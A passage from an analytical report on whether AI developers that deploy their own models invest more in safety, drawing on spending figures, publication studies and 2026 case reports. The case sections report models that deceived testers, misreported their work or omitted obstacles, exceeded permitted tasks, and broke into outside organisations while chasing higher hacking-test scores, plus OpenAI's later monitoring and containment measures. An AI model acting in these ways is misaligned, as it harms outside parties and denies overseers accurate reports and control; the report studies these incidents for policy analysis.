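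Information about grants to outside researchers is easier to find. Google DeepMind has a fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic pays for research fellowships, but the index gives no total. The index lists no dedicated grant programme for the other six companies, which include xAI and all three open-weight developers.

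These sums are small compared with a pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus, though some of the money will go to other causes, such as health. The Foundation can make this promise because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, and it would still own that stake if other firms deployed OpenAI's models.

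Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The computing figure combines safety work with everything else. If the 6% of research computing power that Anthropic reported using for safety in one week was typical, safety research used at most about $540 million of computing in those six months, or 3% of revenue. The true figure must be lower, because much of the computing served customers. This estimate excludes salaries for safety staff.

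Even with the whole filing, people would disagree about what counts as safety spending. The filing commits $200 million to work with governments on AI's economic and social effects, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), and some would include that. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, but a delay has no budget line. thezvi thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety, which a company selling shares has an obvious reason to do. None of this gives a total safety budget to compare with another company's.

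### What the labs publish about deployment

If labs learn about safety by studying their deployed models, as Gan assumes, some of what they learn should appear in published papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an AI model to help identify 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. They split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

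The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, most of which happens before release. Only about 15% to 35% of the testing papers substantively addressed models in use, with similar proportions for companies and universities. Only four papers in the collection examined moderation and filtering, which are among the main safeguards during deployment.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "hallucinations". These words appeared in 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities', including papers that were not about safety. The percentages are only a rough guide to deployment research. A laboratory experiment on flattery by chatbots would count if its abstract used the word "sycophancy", while a study of real users might not count if it used none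 of the listed words.

The overall percentages hide a difference between subjects. The table converts the study's counts into papers per 1,000.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |

Companies published relatively more than universities on accuracy, which paying customers notice, and less on misinformation, which mostly hurts people other than the customers. The theories in earlier sections would predict this. The numbers are small, though, with only eight company papers on misinformation after adjusting for shared authorship.

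The study cannot show whether integrated developers do more deployment research than other developers. All five companies run their own products or services, and the comparison group is universities, which have no customers. Meta also published the weights of its main models for part of the period, but the study did not collect papers from Meta's website.

Companies may also learn a great deal from deployment without publishing it. Strauss and colleagues argue that the firms with the best data on harm have the least reason to publish research on it, since the findings could help people who sue them. They note that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered users of Anthropic's own app but not businesses that used Claude through the API. If that was typical, developers knew less about safety problems in other firms' products than in their own. This fits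 Gan's assumption, but it is only one example.

This research barely covers firms that only deploy models. A developer's own app usually comes with guardrails that may be missing when another firm builds on the same model. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published work on how many of these firms add their own guardrails, or how good those guardrails are. There is therefore almost no evidence on whether companies like the clinic software firm take more or less care than OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

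### Other reasons the companies differ

Founders' aims may explain safety investment better than deployment does. Anthropic says it began as a safety research lab, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a growing share of its board. Like Anthropic, xAI hosts its own models, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Anthropic might well fund as much safety research even if Amazon handled all its sales.

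Size and revenue also affect the comparison, because a large company can publish more safety papers without caring more about safety. Strauss and colleagues count 969 papers on generative AI of every kind from Google DeepMind and 62 from Anthropic. The table of nine developers, which uses a different period and counting method, lists 40 papers on preventing extreme harm from Google DeepMind and 46 from Anthropic. They look similar by number of safety papers but very different by the share of their research devoted to safety, and neither measure is obviously the right one.

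National and EU rules affect several indicators. China requires companies to label AI-generated content, so its three developers get credit for a practice that is voluntary for American companies. All five American companies have published safety frameworks, while the three Chinese developers and France's Mistral have not. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government sets expectations through laws and standards. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, unless the developer makes money from them. An open-weight developer might therefore disclose less simply because the law requires less.

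More capable models also tend to be more closed. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives, because a developer with a strong model can charge for access, while one with a weaker model gains more by letting other firms improve it. Closed models have generally been several months ahead of open ones. A developer with a less capable model may need fewer precautions, so a smaller safety programme does not necessarily mean the developer is less careful.

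Safety concerns can also determine how a company releases its models. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. If developers that worry about safety keep their model weights private and others publish theirs, developers that host their own models will look more careful on average, even if hosting doesn't change how any of them behave.

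That makes six influences besides deployment: founders' aims, size, revenue, regulation, country and capability. A standard statistical model that included all seven would have to estimate eight numbers from nine companies, which are too few to do so reliably. Adding the companies from the Stanford index would not help much, because several are the same firms and data on any number of American labs with hosted flagship models would not show how an American lab with an open-weight flagship would behave.

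### Comparing one model under different arrangements

OpenAI's answers to the questionnaire come close to a better comparison, in which the developer stays the same and only the deployment arrangement changes. Before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them on biology and hacking tasks to estimate how dangerous somebody else could make them. It did no such training for GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps. For a hosted model, it considers it enough to test a version without the usual safety training. Giving up control of deployment therefore led OpenAI to do more of one kind of testing before release. However, these are different models, and hosting GPT-5.5 brings monitoring costs that OpenAI does not have for copies of gpt-oss on other people's computers.

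Using a single model would remove the first problem. Researchers could send the same harmful requests to Claude through Anthropic's own service and through Amazon Bedrock. They could also include a customer that holds its own monitoring records. They would record how many requests each route blocked, how long the responsible company took to notice a pattern of misuse, and how many hours its staff spent on review. For openly released models, they could compare Z.ai's own service with independent hosts that run the same weights. The companies would have to agree to most of this, especially sharing their review records.

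Such a test would measure safety work during deployment but not investment in training, because every route would use the same trained model. To measure training investment, researchers would need cases in which a developer gained or lost control of deployment for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the expiry of an exclusive licence. They could then compare its safety staff and computing power over several years with those of similar developers whose arrangements did not change. They would also have to count the deployer's spending.

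Company records already contain much of the necessary information. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers limited samples of these records and giving accredited auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements, with some legal protection for companies that take part. For the clinic assistant, an auditor with that access could count the wrong doses that reach patients under each arrangement.

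## Case reports from AI companies

AI companies rarely release the records that would settle the question, so outsiders mostly learn about safety decisions from the news. For each case, it helps to ask whether the developer would have acted differently if another company had run the product. Nobody can observe that alternative, but the timing of the decision and the kind of harm at stake often make one answer more likely.

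### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in two of its own products, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, in October 2026. It dropped the plan on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back.

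The cost to OpenAI is hard to estimate, but it was probably modest by the company's standards. Customers already had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which launched in September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It lost perhaps a month of selling a somewhat better product, plus whatever training work it could not reuse.

OpenAI seems to have wanted a new model to behave roughly as well as the last one it had released, though it accepted some decline. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the replacement's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its safety tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving 6.1. Zvi thinks similar scores mean that the company is losing ground, because he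 expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder.

OpenAI invests in safety partly because it sells its coding agent under its own name. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did hurts OpenAI's paying customers.

The timing fits less well. OpenAI has run ChatGPT since 2022, so deploying its own models cannot by itself explain why it shelved one nearly four years later. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes that decision as a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. By then, pressure on the company had grown. Its models had broken into outside systems that summer, including an Australian health database, and the industry's leaders were publicly calling for a slower pace. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's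 release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government had already asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer.

Ownership probably mattered more to how easily OpenAI could act. It had no partner to persuade before pulling the model from ChatGPT, and it could just as easily make the opposite decision next time. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company for the decision but objects that a private firm should not be the one to make it.

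### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on stronger ones, except for safety research.

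Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. The delay could use up half of a three-month lead.

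The benefit looks much smaller when modelled. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can make up most of the lost time. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

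These estimates measure delay, not safety. A lab might use six weeks to repair a serious flaw even if the next model arrives almost on time. But the length of a delay can differ greatly from its effect, which matters if delays are counted as safety investment. The wait also limits internal deployment, so it slows Anthropic's research, while customers can still buy the models the company has already released.

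Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the announcement deserves much credit. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company had also told investors about the delay in its share-sale filing of 26 October, listing it as a business risk. And Anthropic released three models between late September and early November, so its products for that season arrived on schedule. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for another reason.

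The filing weakens part of this criticism, as Tech Trenches concedes. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move something. Anthropic also gave up more in an earlier case, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company a good part of its several-month lead.

Anthropic is an awkward example of a firm that owns its product. *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (Big Technology, 2025) reports Amodei as saying that most of Anthropic's revenue came from other companies that built its models into their own products. Much of its revenue still comes through cloud partners. Anthropic accepted delays anyway, which suggests that a developer does not have to own the final product to hold a model back, though it does need control of the weights and some reason to wait.

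One such reason is protection against theft. The company spent part of the delay securing the weights, its most valuable asset. Any developer that keeps its weights private has the same motive, whether or not it deploys the model itself. A developer that publishes its weights no longer needs to protect them from theft once the model is released.

Amodei's explanation has little to do with deployment either. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or lead for its mission. He also describes pressure from hiring. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm, written eleven days after its shares began trading, so it needs some discounting. But the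 hiring pressure he describes would work equally well on a developer that licensed out every model.

Delays like these also depend on the people who choose them. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

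Holding back a release may set a developer back less than it appears to, because Chinese labs learn from American models once those are public. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that these labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. Holding back a model keeps them from copying it, but does nothing about an American rival that releases its own model in the meantime.

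### Character.AI as developer, then as deployer

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by two former Google engineers, was unusually integrated at first. It trained its own models, adapted them for conversation and ran the app in which people talked to characters built on them. In a 2024 statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company called this a "full stack approach".

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Character.AI user, died by suicide in February 2024, while the company still worked this way. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the company neither alerted her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). No court ruled on her claims, because Character.AI and Google settled her case and several other families' cases in early 2026. Character.AI has said it takes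 safety seriously.

If the allegations are right, integration failed in a case where the theory gives it a good chance of working. The company knew its users, had its name on the app, and could change both the model and the product around it without asking anyone. The harm was also traceable, since conversations leave a record. But the company seems to have lacked a reason to act before the first lawsuit, because a teenager spending hours talking to a character counts as a success by the usual commercial measures.

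Character.AI's ownership structure changed in August 2024, when Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders, and the company began to rely more on other developers' models. By 2025 it had stopped building its own models and instead deployed open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Its chief executive at the time told Wired that it had given up its founders' ambitions for artificial general intelligence, Futurism reported.

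Of these cases, this one comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, and it appears to favour separation. Character.AI introduced its main limits for minors after the change, including an end to open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. It had also said that using outside models would free resources for adapting models and improving the product, which could include safety work. But the lawsuits and new state legislation arrived in the same period, and they are a far more obvious reason to restrict teenagers' use than the source of the model. The accusations also continued. Kentucky sued in January 2026, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

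The bankruptcy of October 2026 seems to have resulted mainly from operating losses rather than neglect of safety. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* cites court papers in which the company reported losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mostly because of computing and the pay of AI specialists. That is around $100 million a year, and in 2025 it had hoped to reach annual revenue of only about $50 million. It listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, which losses at that rate would exhaust in six months to a year even without a lawsuit. The chief executive also mentioned legal and regulatory trouble, and the legal claims probably made it harder to find a buyer or new investors.

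A company in this condition has very little to lose from a large judgment, which is the problem with limited liability. Anyone with an unsettled claim now depends on what the sale brings in. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the technology, and Character.AI announced in December that a bidder had won the platform for over $32 million, subject to court approval.

### An internal test that reached another company

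In July 2026 OpenAI announced that models it was testing internally had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had found the intrusion about a week earlier. The models were trying to score higher on a test of their hacking ability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI trained the models, chose the test and owned the environment they ran in, so no outside deployer could have refused the models or checked their activity under a contract.

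OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on its largest reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It had not taken the fairly ordinary step of monitoring every run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI's response was expensive. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. It required stronger isolation for any work that executes model-written code. It also introduced automated monitors that read the model's internal activity and actions and alert staff to suspected violations. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. It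 estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing being monitored, so $100 million of monitored work would need roughly another $20 million.

OpenAI could have paid for all this before July but did so only afterwards. The harm fell on an outsider, so it threatened OpenAI's reputation and freedom from regulation only once it became public, and the spending followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

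But leaving deployment to other companies, the usual form of separation, would not have prevented the incident. A developer that licensed every model to others would still have to test each one first, on its own computers and with its own staff. Other companies besides OpenAI also had similar incidents. The table uses the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

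| Developer | Made public in 2026 | Organisations its models broke into | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intrusion |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three, unnamed | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | One | Not stated |
| Google | 18 September | Three | The Wall Street Journal made an inquiry |

In Meta's case, a separate security company, Irregular, was running the test, and Meta attributed the incident to a configuration mistake that gave the model internet access. An outside firm adds protection only if it is responsible for containing the model and does so well.

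All four companies sell their own products, but the table does not show that integrated developers are more dangerous. These companies have some of the most capable models and test them heavily for hacking ability, and a smaller developer that never searched its old test records would have nothing to report.

Since then OpenAI has tried to add some of the scrutiny that an outside deployer might have provided. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. In the same month the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside it as assessors. Altman had promised them access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise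 State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replies that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet.

A cloud company can decline to sell a model it distrusts, but an assessor can only report the problem, using information the developer has agreed to show.

### A joint board for Microsoft and OpenAI

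Microsoft and OpenAI once tried to formally divide control of the GPT models. OpenAI trained them, Microsoft built them into products such as its search engine Bing, and a joint Deployment Safety Board had to approve the most capable ones before either company could release them. On paper, this let each company check the other.

In 2024 Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that, according to former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. The version used an early form of the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft first disputed the account, then confirmed that Bing had run small tests the board had not reviewed beforehand, but said they received approval later.

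In this case, Microsoft, the deployer, went ahead without the developer's approval. It had a commercial reason to hurry, since it was trying to catch Google in search, and it had the model running in its own service. A developer's right to approve releases is weak when the deployer can start without asking. A merged company could not have had this dispute, but it also would not have needed a second company's approval. Separate ownership explains why there were two parties with different priorities, but it does not explain the lapse very well, because a new procedure and a small trial could produce the same failure between two departments of one firm.

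Much of that arrangement has ended. Amazon now sells OpenAI's models too, so a board of two companies could no longer oversee every large deployer. Some of the outside pressure on releases now comes from the government, as with its request over GPT-5.6.

### Open weights in American companies

The developer of an open-weight model and the company that deploys it may never speak. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The firms like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider their use a security risk. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive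 infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

A firm that adopts one of these models gains a good deal of control over safety. It can run the model on its own computers, retrain it for its own purpose and keep a version it trusts for as long as it likes, so the developer can't gain leverage over the firm by retiring that version. But the developer would not learn about a problem unless somebody reported it, and the firm would have to install any fix itself.

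The chairs also warn that removing the models later would take years. A government that discovered a serious fault in an open-weight model would have to find every company using the model and persuade or order each one to stop. By contrast, Anthropic only had to ask AWS to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from Amazon Bedrock.

The chairs' examples show that AI models are increasingly developed by one company and deployed by another, but they don't show how this affects safety investment. These firms chose the models for their price and convenience. Nobody has reported whether Airbnb or DoorDash spends more on guardrails than it would with a hosted American model, or whether the Chinese developers spent less on safety because other companies would deploy their models.

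The warnings about open-weight models also come partly from their competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the American labs' concerns are genuine, but that the labs are commercially vulnerable. The same article cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models are just over four months behind the best closed American ones. A lab with such a small lead gains from strict rules on open models whether or not the rules make anyone safer.

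### Remedies in a hospital supply chain

Responsibility for a hospital's AI tool can be divided, because a single tool may combine a model, data and software from several firms. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, whose 2025 study of AI supply chains appeared earlier, worked through a health-care example in three simplified markets: a vertically integrated one, a horizontally integrated one (where firms at the same stage are combined), and a free market of separate suppliers. They considered recourse, repair, reparation and prevention as responses to harm. They mainly argue that the response a person can get depends on their position and power in the chain.

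Suppose a clinic's AI assistant starts to give wrong doses. If one company supplies both the model and the clinic software, the clinic knows whom to call, and the supplier can retrain the model as well as change the software. But if the supplier does nothing, the clinic may have no alternative. With separate suppliers, the clinic can replace the software firm, or the firm can replace the model. But the firm may blame the model maker while the model maker blames the firm's customisation, and the patient, who has no contract with either, has to wait while they settle the dispute.

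Integration therefore seems better for repair, and competition better for leaving a bad supplier, at least in this example. The study is a structured thought experiment and did not follow real hospitals through failures. It is useful for showing what such research should record, including how long a repair takes and who pays for it.

### Which decisions become public

OpenAI's shelved model shows that a company can hold back its own product over alignment tests. Character.AI's history makes it hard to believe that developing and deploying its own models is enough to make a company careful. These cases can't establish how often either happens, because that would require also counting the decisions that were never reported.

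Those missing decisions are probably not a random sample. When OpenAI cancels a model that its customers are expecting, newspapers report it. If the clinic software firm tested a model, disliked the results and bought another, it would have no reason to tell anyone, so careful behaviour may be almost invisible when different companies develop and deploy a model. Bad behaviour can stay hidden too. Google's models broke into three companies in May 2026, and the public learned of it four months later because a newspaper asked.

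Anthropic's review comes closest to supplying a rate, since it covered 141,000 test runs and found break-ins at three organisations. But it covers only one developer's tests and offers no comparison with a developer that leaves deployment to others. Determining whether ownership changes how often companies hold a model back would require a list of every release that both kinds of developer had planned, including those they cancelled before announcing them.
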